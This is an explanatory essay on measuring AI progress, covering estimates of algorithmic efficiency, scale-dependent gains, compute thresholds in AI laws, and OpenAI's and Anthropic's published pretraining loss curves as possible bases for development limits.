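The first estimates came from image recognition. In 2020, Hernandez and Brown at OpenAI found that the compute needed to match the 2012 network AlexNet had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Erdil and Besiroglu used a statistical model and estimated a halving time of nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 25 months.

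Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied the same approach to text. They gathered results for more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023. For 231 of these, they knew the perplexity on a standard text, the publication date, the number of parameters and the amount of training text. They started from the Chinchilla formula and assumed that progress multiplies the effective parameters and the effective text by fixed factors each year:

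N_eff = N · e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D · e^(b(Y − Y₀)).

Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the rates of progress. Compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate a + b. If effective parameters and effective text each doubled every 16 months, effective compute would double every eight months.

Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given perplexity halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This is a 2.8-fold efficiency gain per year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. They made the estimate after testing about 90 versions of the formula on models left out of the fit. Growth in compute still contributed more to the improvement over this period than better methods did. The study covers only pretraining.

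Later estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the December 2025 study behind the ECI, used ECI scores instead of perplexity, so its estimates include some gains from reinforcement learning. Its main method gave a sixfold gain a year, ranging from twofold to 50-fold across model families, and two other methods gave tenfold and 20-fold. Epoch AI's article gives its writer's best guess of about tenfold a year, counting all stages of training, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold.

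These ranges are so wide mainly because outsiders know the training compute of few models. A common way to estimate the rate is to fix a score and track how the compute used by models that reach it falls over time, but one odd pair of models can produce an absurd result. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year. The post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues for a very high rate. A reader objected that the result depends on models such as Grok and Llama, whose developers probably used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Wasteful models are easy to beat on efficiency, so a rate measured from them is weak evidence of how fast the most efficient companies are progressing.

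"Algorithmic progress" may also be a poor name for what these studies measure. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2. Epoch AI's article suggests that changes in network design are unlikely to explain a gain that large, and that better training data, including text written by other models, accounts for much of it.

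### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Over that range, its advantage grew about 2.6-fold for each tenfold increase in compute. When loss is plotted against compute on log-log axes, the transformer's line is steeper than the LSTM's, so the horizontal gap between them widens as compute increases.

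The gain from switching from OpenAI's 2020 rule for dividing compute between model size and training data to the Chinchilla rule also depends on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports that in the study, the two rules were about equally efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP, but the Chinchilla rule was at least ten times as efficient at the scale of the largest models. Most of the smaller improvements mattered little. One group of changes would have given a 3.5-fold gain if their separate effects had multiplied, but combined they gave only a 1.3-fold gain.

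This makes a large difference to the measured rate of progress from 2017 to 2025.

| Assumption about training compute | Total efficiency gain | Gain per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| It grew as it did historically | 21,400 times | 3.5 times | 7 months |
| It stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP | 155 times | 1.9 times | 13 months |

The first row is close to the 2024 estimate of eight months. Gundlach and colleagues therefore suggest that much of the progress earlier studies recorded as steady invention may have come from using a few old inventions at increasing scale.

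Their largest experiment used only 10¹⁸ FLOP, and those with LSTMs stayed below 10¹⁷, so the figure of 21,400 depends on extending the curves by about five orders of magnitude. They also took their estimate of the effect of better data from other studies and left out reinforcement learning. Forethought thinks they may have understated the role of scale, because they treated mixture-of-experts designs as a constant twofold gain. Two other studies estimate gains of 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and 20-fold at 10²⁰, and in both the gain rises with compute. The larger estimate is for the smaller scale, which shows how poorly researchers know these gains. The idea that some gains grow with scale is well supported, but the exact multipliers for today's largest models are mostly guesses.

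If efficiency gains grow with scale, no single multiplier can convert operations to effective compute for models of every size. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the example of a hypothetical method that is 1.1 times as efficient as its predecessor at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP. Applying the gain measured at the smaller scale to models at the larger scale would understate the larger models' effective compute by a factor of 3.6.

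The error is smaller for neighbouring generations. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the second model, so the efficiency gain appears to be 3.3-fold. If the company tested its 2026 methods at the 2025 scale, it might find a 2.5-fold gain. A multiplier that is adequate for two successive models can still be very wrong for comparing GPT-2 with GPT-6.

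### Aschenbrenner's forecast

In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner based a widely read forecast on effective compute. He called his method "counting the OOMs", or orders of magnitude. He estimated that effective compute had grown by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and he compared this leap to the one from a preschooler to a bright high-school student. He expected more training compute and better algorithms to each add about half an order of magnitude a year. His best guess was that effective compute would grow by five more orders of magnitude by the end of 2027.

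He treated a third source of progress, which he called "unhobbling", separately. It means removing obstacles that keep a model from using the abilities it has, for example by giving it tools or time to reason. Given all three sources, he thought it plausible that models could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

The sum is open to several objections. It treats compute and algorithms as independent, but if efficiency gains depend on scale, a slowdown in compute would also slow algorithmic progress. Its total ranges from three to six orders of magnitude, a 1,000-fold difference between the low and high ends. "Unhobbling" also overlaps with algorithmic progress. The ECI-based estimate of sixfold a year already includes some of the benefit of reasoning, so adding a separate allowance for reasoning counts that part twice. The weakest step is the last one, from effective compute to ability.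 Comparisons with schoolchildren do not measure a model's ability, and one earlier leap is not enough to show that the next leap of the same size on a logarithmic scale will matter as much.

His numbers for effective compute have nevertheless proved fairly accurate. The table compares them with GPT-6, which OpenAI released three and a half years after GPT-4.

| Orders of magnitude above GPT-4 | Aschenbrenner's range for the end of 2027 | GPT-6, September 2026 |
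|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2 to 3 | 1.4 to 2 |
| Algorithms | 1 to 3 | 1.7 at threefold a year, 2.7 at sixfold |
| Total | 3 to 6, best guess 5 | 3.1 to 4.7 |

At a steady pace, his best guess would have reached about 3.7 by September 2026, near the middle of the range in the last row. But the compute figure for GPT-6 is based on an assumed training run of two to four months, and the algorithmic figure is only a general rate multiplied by the elapsed time. Progress was also less regular than he expected. GPT-5 was about 0.4 orders of magnitude above GPT-4 in compute, whereas his trend implied 1.2.

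His forecast about AI researchers has another year to run, so it is too early to judge. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. But none of the models in Epoch AI's test on real work met its standard for an employee.

### What Anthropic disclosed

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan published Anthropic's pretraining losses and some information about compute. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese AI publication 机器之心, gives a detailed account. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, said the same day that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that many took much less.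 Both said that outsiders had typically overestimated the company's training compute.

In the forum discussion that backslashN started, Nesov thought that Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026, was probably trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. If he is right and GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, training compute grew less than fivefold between the two models, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. Aschenbrenner's trend would have put models released in 2026 between 1.4 and 1.8 orders of magnitude above GPT-4. Yet the estimated METR time horizon grew more than a hundredfold, from five minutes for GPT-4 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Part of that growth comes from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which Kaplan's "algorithmic progress" presumably includes.

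In its statement, Anthropic gave no figure for any particular model, and "most" allows for important exceptions. Nesov noted that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could well have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and he guessed 3 × 10²⁶ for the first version of Fable 5. The statement also does not cover unreleased models or Claude models from 2025, so it does not directly correct Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶ for Opus 4. backslashN reports a clarification on Twitter that the figures include reinforcement learning.

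The statement also doesn't cover the compute a company uses outside the final training of its models. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in one run, but that he also considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning still need so much of it. A company that runs thousands of experiments to find a better method has used compute to make algorithmic progress. A low figure for one run is therefore consistent with Anthropic's spending on compute growing fourfold each year.

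Outsiders cannot check the figures, but METR's assessment supports part of the claim. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including its training compute, and Lorica writes that they were confident faster growth in training compute did not explain the recent acceleration. The size of that acceleration is less certain. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4-fold when it included other companies' models. Anthropic told METR that it had removed evidence from the assessment because the information could speed up other developers.

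### Laws that draw a line at a power of ten

Several laws use training compute to determine which models need extra oversight. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold for a "frontier model" at 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 is above the European threshold and that GPT-5, at about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is below the threshold in the two state laws.

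There are good practical reasons for compute thresholds. A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will take before it starts, when there is no model to test. Operations are also easier to count than abilities, and a high threshold spares universities and small companies. Among models built in the same year with similar methods, the one trained with more compute is usually more capable. Regulators can also use a threshold alongside other criteria. Under the AI Act, a developer can argue that its model lacks dangerous capabilities, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold or change it.

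The same compute arguably means different things in different years, because a fixed number of operations trains a better model each year. The table shows how quickly models improve for the same compute at the rates estimated above, assuming the same multiplier holds at this scale.

| Efficiency gain per year | Compute needed after two years for what once took 10²⁶ FLOP | Time until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough |
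|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 years |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 years |
| 10 times | 10²⁴ | 1 year |

SB 53's power-of-ten threshold is also crude. It counts integer and floating-point operations alike and doesn't adjust for precision, so a developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic could cross the threshold with the same chips in the same time. Outsiders often couldn't tell whether it had, because even Epoch AI's "confident" estimates may be wrong by a factor of three. The threshold also excludes the inference compute a model uses to reason, although this can greatly improve its answers.

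According to the Chinese technology news site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish said a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP alone could miss capable models. He said such a threshold had already left an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face outside regulation. Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believed its training was more efficient, though he had no data on theirs. He also wanted rules to consider what a model can do and how much AI speeds up research.

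Lowering the threshold would cover many models that are now exempt, but according to the table it would offset only about one to four years of progress. SB 53 still applies to a developer that keeps most of its models small, because one model above the threshold makes it a "frontier developer". The exemption matters more for the individual models below the threshold, which do not need the reports that the law requires for each new frontier model. To keep its definitions current, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review them every year from 2027.

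Proposals to cap training runs depend even more on the rate of algorithmic progress than proposals to report them. Forethought discusses a draft international agreement that would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The drafters assumed that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, so they wanted to restrict research on algorithms as well. If most efficiency gains appear only at larger scale, a cap would also slow algorithmic progress, and there would be less need to restrict research.

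Anthropic's disclosure suggests the opposite, because its models kept improving while most stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP. backslashN worried that computing clusters too small for inspectors to monitor might soon be able to train dangerous models. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. He guessed that the first Fable 5 used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If so, methods three times as efficient would still need 10²⁶ FLOP to match it, which is 100 times the cap in the draft agreement.

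## Is prediction loss a better yardstick than compute?

Prediction loss measures how well the finished base model predicts text, so it reflects improvements in methods and training text that a count of operations misses. The leading laboratories rarely publish it. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI released the losses of 13 base models, and Anthropic published its own loss curve twelve days later. OpenAI wants developers to use loss as one basis for shared limits on AI development, while Anthropic thinks such limits would miss too much.

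### OpenAI's loss curve

Pachocki argues that AI progress depends most on how quickly developers learn to train better compressors. He therefore proposes loss, or equivalently perplexity, as a measure for comparing developers and a basis for safety standards. He acknowledges that loss figures give competitors a clearer view of where OpenAI stands.

OpenAI measured all 13 losses on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training, as it had done for its GPT-4 forecast. The software company Weights & Biases wrote in a post about GPT-4.5 that public tests had become unreliable, because models trained on much of the internet had often seen the questions or close variants.

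GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Newer models are below 0.8, and Pachocki says that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. The forum writer gw guesses from the labels on OpenAI's chart that the model behind one such result was GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model with the same pretraining (*gw's Shortform*, 2026).

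| Measure | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Model at 0.76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Perplexity | 2.69 | 2.48 | 2.14 |
| Typical probability of the correct token | 37% | 40% | 47% |
| Bits needed to store one token | 1.43 | 1.31 | 1.10 |

From GPT-4 to the model with a loss of 0.76, loss fell by 16% and perplexity by 14%. These figures are averages per token, and small gains on each token multiply over a longer passage. A typical function of 100 tokens would be about 3.3 million times as likely under the newer model as under GPT-4 (e^(100 × 0.15)).

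Because loss is the logarithm of perplexity, a chart of loss on a linear axis has the same shape as a chart of perplexity on a logarithmic one. A fall of 0.15 in loss always cuts perplexity by 14%, but the absolute change depends on the starting point. Perplexity drops by 0.35 when loss falls from 0.91 to 0.76, and by 1.03 when loss falls from 2.00 to 1.85.

Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses of 0.68 to 0.70. He is guessing from earlier experience, since no formula connects a given loss to a given ability. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's vertical axis.

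### The break in early 2026

Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight lines to loss over time, with a break in February 2026, and left out an unreleased model that OpenAI had also plotted. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. A fall of 0.15 would take almost seven years at the first rate and less than one year at the second.

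The ratio of 7.1 is uncertain because the first rate is close to zero, so a small change in that rate changes the ratio a lot. The speed-up is between fourfold and tenfold, depending on how METR fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The first line also averages over an uneven period. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, more than three and a half years' worth at 0.022 a year. It then changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, apart from a temporary improvement with the much larger GPT-4.5.

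A change of tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, could account for part of the flat stretch. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI switched tokenizers with GPT-4o and may not have corrected the chart for it. Suppose one tokenizer splits a file into 1,000 tokens and another splits it into 800. A model with a loss of 0.80 per token using the first tokenizer predicts the file as well as a model with a loss of 1.00 per token using the second, since the total loss is 800 in both cases. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens removes the problem.

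If the newer tokenizer produced 5% fewer tokens on OpenAI's code, correcting for this would lower every loss from GPT-4o onwards by about 0.045. Spread over three years, that would raise the early rate of decline from 0.022 to roughly 0.037 a year and reduce the speed-up from sevenfold to about fourfold. But the tokenizer changed in 2024, so the change cannot explain why loss began to fall quickly in 2026.

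Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. One of his objections is that OpenAI tests on code, and recent models have trained with more emphasis on code, so their losses may have fallen faster there than on other text. OpenAI also admits that its test sample is small. This matters less for comparisons between models than for any one model's loss, because OpenAI tested all 13 on the same text.

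*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* provides some evidence against the objection about code. Ivanov measured the losses of 19 open-weight models on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, and found that the three were strongly correlated. His main results hardly depended on which of the three losses he used. But he did not test OpenAI's models, and the correlations were weaker for some individual datasets.

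The timing best fits a different explanation, that OpenAI released several years of delayed gains together. gw points out that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from about March 2026, close to the break in METR's chart. For the two years before that, OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining and was also selling smaller models. gw puts five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2, enough time for successive larger runs if each took three or four months and some overlapped. gw doesn't claim this explanation is certain, but thinks others should have to beat it.

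AI assistance may also have sped up the research itself, as METR believes it did at Anthropic. Both explanations could be true. Loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up its backlog, but faster research could keep the decline going. Pachocki thinks a similar run of pretraining advances is conceivable as soon as 2027. There are only about nine months of data after the break, which is too little to tell the explanations apart.

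### How much compute does a fall in loss represent?

OpenAI's chart shows loss against time. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) says he would love to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. OpenAI has not published the compute figures, and outsiders cannot infer them from the losses alone because any estimate depends on the irreducible loss of OpenAI's code.

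Suppose the loss above the floor falls as compute to the power −0.154, as in DeepMind's published Chinchilla formula, and nothing else changes. The increase in compute needed to move from loss L₁ to loss L₂ with a floor E is then

C₂/C₁ = ((L₁ − E)/(L₂ − E))^(1/0.154).

Nobody has measured the floor for OpenAI's code, so the table tries two values.

| Fall in loss | Compute needed if the floor is 0.3 | Compute needed if the floor is 0.6 |
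|---|---|---|
| 0.99 to 0.91 | 2.2 times | 4.4 times |
| 0.91 to 0.76 | 6 times | 73 times |
| 0.76 to 0.68 | 3.5 times | 90 times |

If the floor is 0.3, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 corresponds to less than one order of magnitude of compute, but if it is 0.6, the fall corresponds to almost a full GPT generation by the old convention. The two estimates differ even more for the next fall, to 0.68, the bottom of the range where Pachocki expects transformative capabilities. A developer could get there with a modest increase in scale if the floor is 0.3, but would need 90 times the compute or an equivalent improvement in methods if it is 0.6.

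GPT-6 took an estimated 25 to 100 times as much compute as GPT-4. If GPT-6.2 shares GPT-6's pretraining, a floor of 0.3 would imply a loss between 0.60 and 0.67, well below 0.76, even without allowing for better methods. The higher floor fits better, but this is weak evidence for it. The exponent comes from DeepMind's models and text, and a smaller exponent for OpenAI's code would also explain why loss did not fall further. The estimate of GPT-6's compute could also be wrong.

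Loss also fails to show when a developer reaches the same result at a lower cost. GPT-4o was probably far smaller than GPT-4, which would greatly reduce spending on chips, but it predicted OpenAI's code about as well. A chart of loss therefore shows almost no progress between the two.

### Why the ECI shows no matching break

If loss tracks general ability, a sudden improvement in loss should also appear in test scores. METR found no break at the same point in the Epoch Capabilities Index or in its own METR Capability Index (MCI). The scores of OpenAI's best models allow a rough check. Epoch AI lists o3 at 147.06 in April 2025 and GPT-5.2 Pro at 155.07 that December, a rate of about 12 points a year. GPT-6 Astra reached 166 in September 2026, so the rate after December rose only slightly, to about 14 points a year, far short of a sevenfold increase.

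Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich offer a possible explanation in a METR research note of 5 December, Techkoll reports. They propose that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, as well as in how well their base models predict text. A model that uses a long chain of reasoning effectively can score higher even if its base model is hardly better. OpenAI's models have differed over time in the balance between these two strengths, and both indices let models use output tokens flexibly. METR reviews such notes less than its full reports.

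Reasoning does not lower a base model's loss, so OpenAI's loss curve could not show the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but the ECI did. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum page begun in 2024, observes that the index began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, and that OpenAI's models accounted for the change. Anthropic's models had a similar speed-up in late 2025, which many people attributed to AI systems helping with research. The blogger nostalgebraist suspects that it was instead the same effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later.

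Epoch AI also found that the 2024 acceleration coincided with heavier reinforcement learning, more inference compute and models that write out their reasoning. One of its four measures, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. WeirdML V2 is a programming test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on such restricted conditions.

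METR's explanation is that OpenAI's test scores rose in 2024 and 2025 mainly because its models used tokens better, while more of the gain in 2026 came from better base models, so the combined rate of improvement could stay fairly steady. Researchers could test this by giving the same models problems to answer without written reasoning. If METR is right, those scores should improve faster after February 2026, as loss did. Alternatively, the curve that the ECI assumes may distort the distances between models and hide the break.

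### Anthropic's curve and Kaplan's objections

Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's. METR thinks this is partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. This somewhat supports the idea that OpenAI had a backlog, since a company that had made steady progress would have had less to catch up on.

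The curves can show when each company's progress sped up or slowed down, but not which company has the better model. Each company used a different dataset, and some texts are much easier to predict than others. The Chinchilla formula gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.94 on DeepMind's text, about twice GPT-4's loss on OpenAI's code, but most of that gap may reflect the text rather than the models. Different tokenizers also distort the comparison unless both companies measure loss per character.

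A fair comparison needs shared text that no developer has trained on. Public text soon ends up in training data, and OpenAI is unlikely to give its private code to rivals. An independent body could keep a secret collection of text and test every model on it, but it would need access to base models, which the leading companies do not normally release. Don't Worry About the Vase argues that the values need not be comparable across companies at first, because how loss changes within one family of models is already informative.

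Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and says developers can use it to forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But one of his objections to basing a limit on it is that loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, which has greatly raised models' ECI scores while hardly changing their loss.

GPT-4o and o3, whose losses were almost equal, are the clearest case. The gap between their ECI scores of 127 and 149 is worth well over a year of progress at the rates above, and loss shows almost none of it. (Epoch AI's table of leading models gives o3 147.06, perhaps because it dates from a different version of the index.)

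Loss can rank a less capable model above a more capable one. GPT-4.5 predicted OpenAI's code better than any other OpenAI model until 2026, and about as well as GPT-5.5, which came out more than a year later. Yet it scored 0.56 units below GPT-5 on the original ECI scale, or roughly 14 points on the public one, and about 11 points below o3. GPT-4.5 probably also took more training compute than GPT-5, so switching from compute to loss would not have corrected their order.

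Even without reinforcement learning, a lower loss does not guarantee better answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) warns against blindly trusting perplexity to choose between models. One reason is that whether an answer is right can depend on very few of its tokens. A hypothetical 100-token answer might be right only if a single token, such as a digit, is correct.

| | Loss on the digit | Loss on each of the other 99 tokens | Average loss |
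|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, 90% sure of the right digit | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.526 |
| Model B, 10% sure of the right digit | 2.30 | 0.50 | 0.518 |

Model B has the lower loss but usually gets the answer wrong. Errors like this tend to matter less when the difference in loss is large. Raschka finds it fascinating that loss still correlates so well with how good models seem in practice, even though it measures prediction and not success at tasks.

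### Loss as a common limit

Pachocki proposes that laboratories adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. A company would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a particular milestone. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure to track and set limits on. A METR colleague who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, was unsure perplexity was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than compute alone, because efficiency gains account for a large part of the recent acceleration.

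The best argument for loss over compute is that loss reflects algorithmic progress. A developer who trains a better base model with the same number of operations would stay under a compute limit but move closer to a loss limit. Regulators would not need to estimate algorithmic progress to keep a loss limit at the same level of pretraining strength. Developers can still plan compute more exactly than loss, but scaling laws narrow the difference. With forecasts as accurate as Marin's for Delphi, a company using a familiar recipe could often tell in advance whether a model was likely to cross a loss limit.

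A common limit would also have to be hard to game. In a deliberately silly example from Ivanov, a model never outputs the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its loss on text with that letter is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable at everything else.

A less obvious version of the trick would also work. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.70, and its developer makes it assign a probability of one in a billion to each token in a group that makes up 1% of the test text. The loss on each of those tokens is 20.7, and the average rises to 0.99 × 0.70 + 0.01 × 20.7 = 0.90. The model would appear to be about as strong as GPT-4. An inspector who saw only the average would miss the trick, which would be visible in the loss on individual tokens.

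Other methods would be harder to call cheating. A developer could leave most code out of pretraining and train on it later, after measuring the base model's loss. It could also stop pretraining just short of the limit and call further training on ordinary text fine-tuning. Any rule would therefore have to define where pretraining ends and which version of the model the developer must test.

Even an accurately measured limit would leave room for progress through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Ivanov estimated how much, using 19 open-weight reasoning models with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He adjusted the losses for differences between tokenizers and tested the models on text written after all of them had finished training. He fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its base model's loss and its release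 date. The coefficient on the date measures how fast scores rose among models whose base models had the same loss.

| Trend in ECI scores | Points a year | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models at a fixed loss | 6.9 | 4.8 to 9.0 (95% interval) |
| Best open-weight models | 13.3 | 11.6 to 14.9 (90% interval) |

The first rate is 52% of the second, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading closed models, a cap on loss would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. After two years under a cap, scores would still rise by about 14 points, nearly as much as the 16-point gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra.

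The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores, but 19 models are a small sample. Newer models tend to have both lower losses and better later training, so the two effects are hard to separate precisely. Restricting the analysis to one laboratory's models changed the estimate more than other variations did, but 52% remained within the margin of error.

Ivanov is also unsure whether the result would carry over to the leading companies, especially once a cap was in force. None of the models in his study came from a developer that had to stop improving its base models. A company in that position would probably move staff and chips to reinforcement learning, which could make scores at a fixed loss rise faster than 6.9 points a year. But the gains from later training might run out without better base models to build on.
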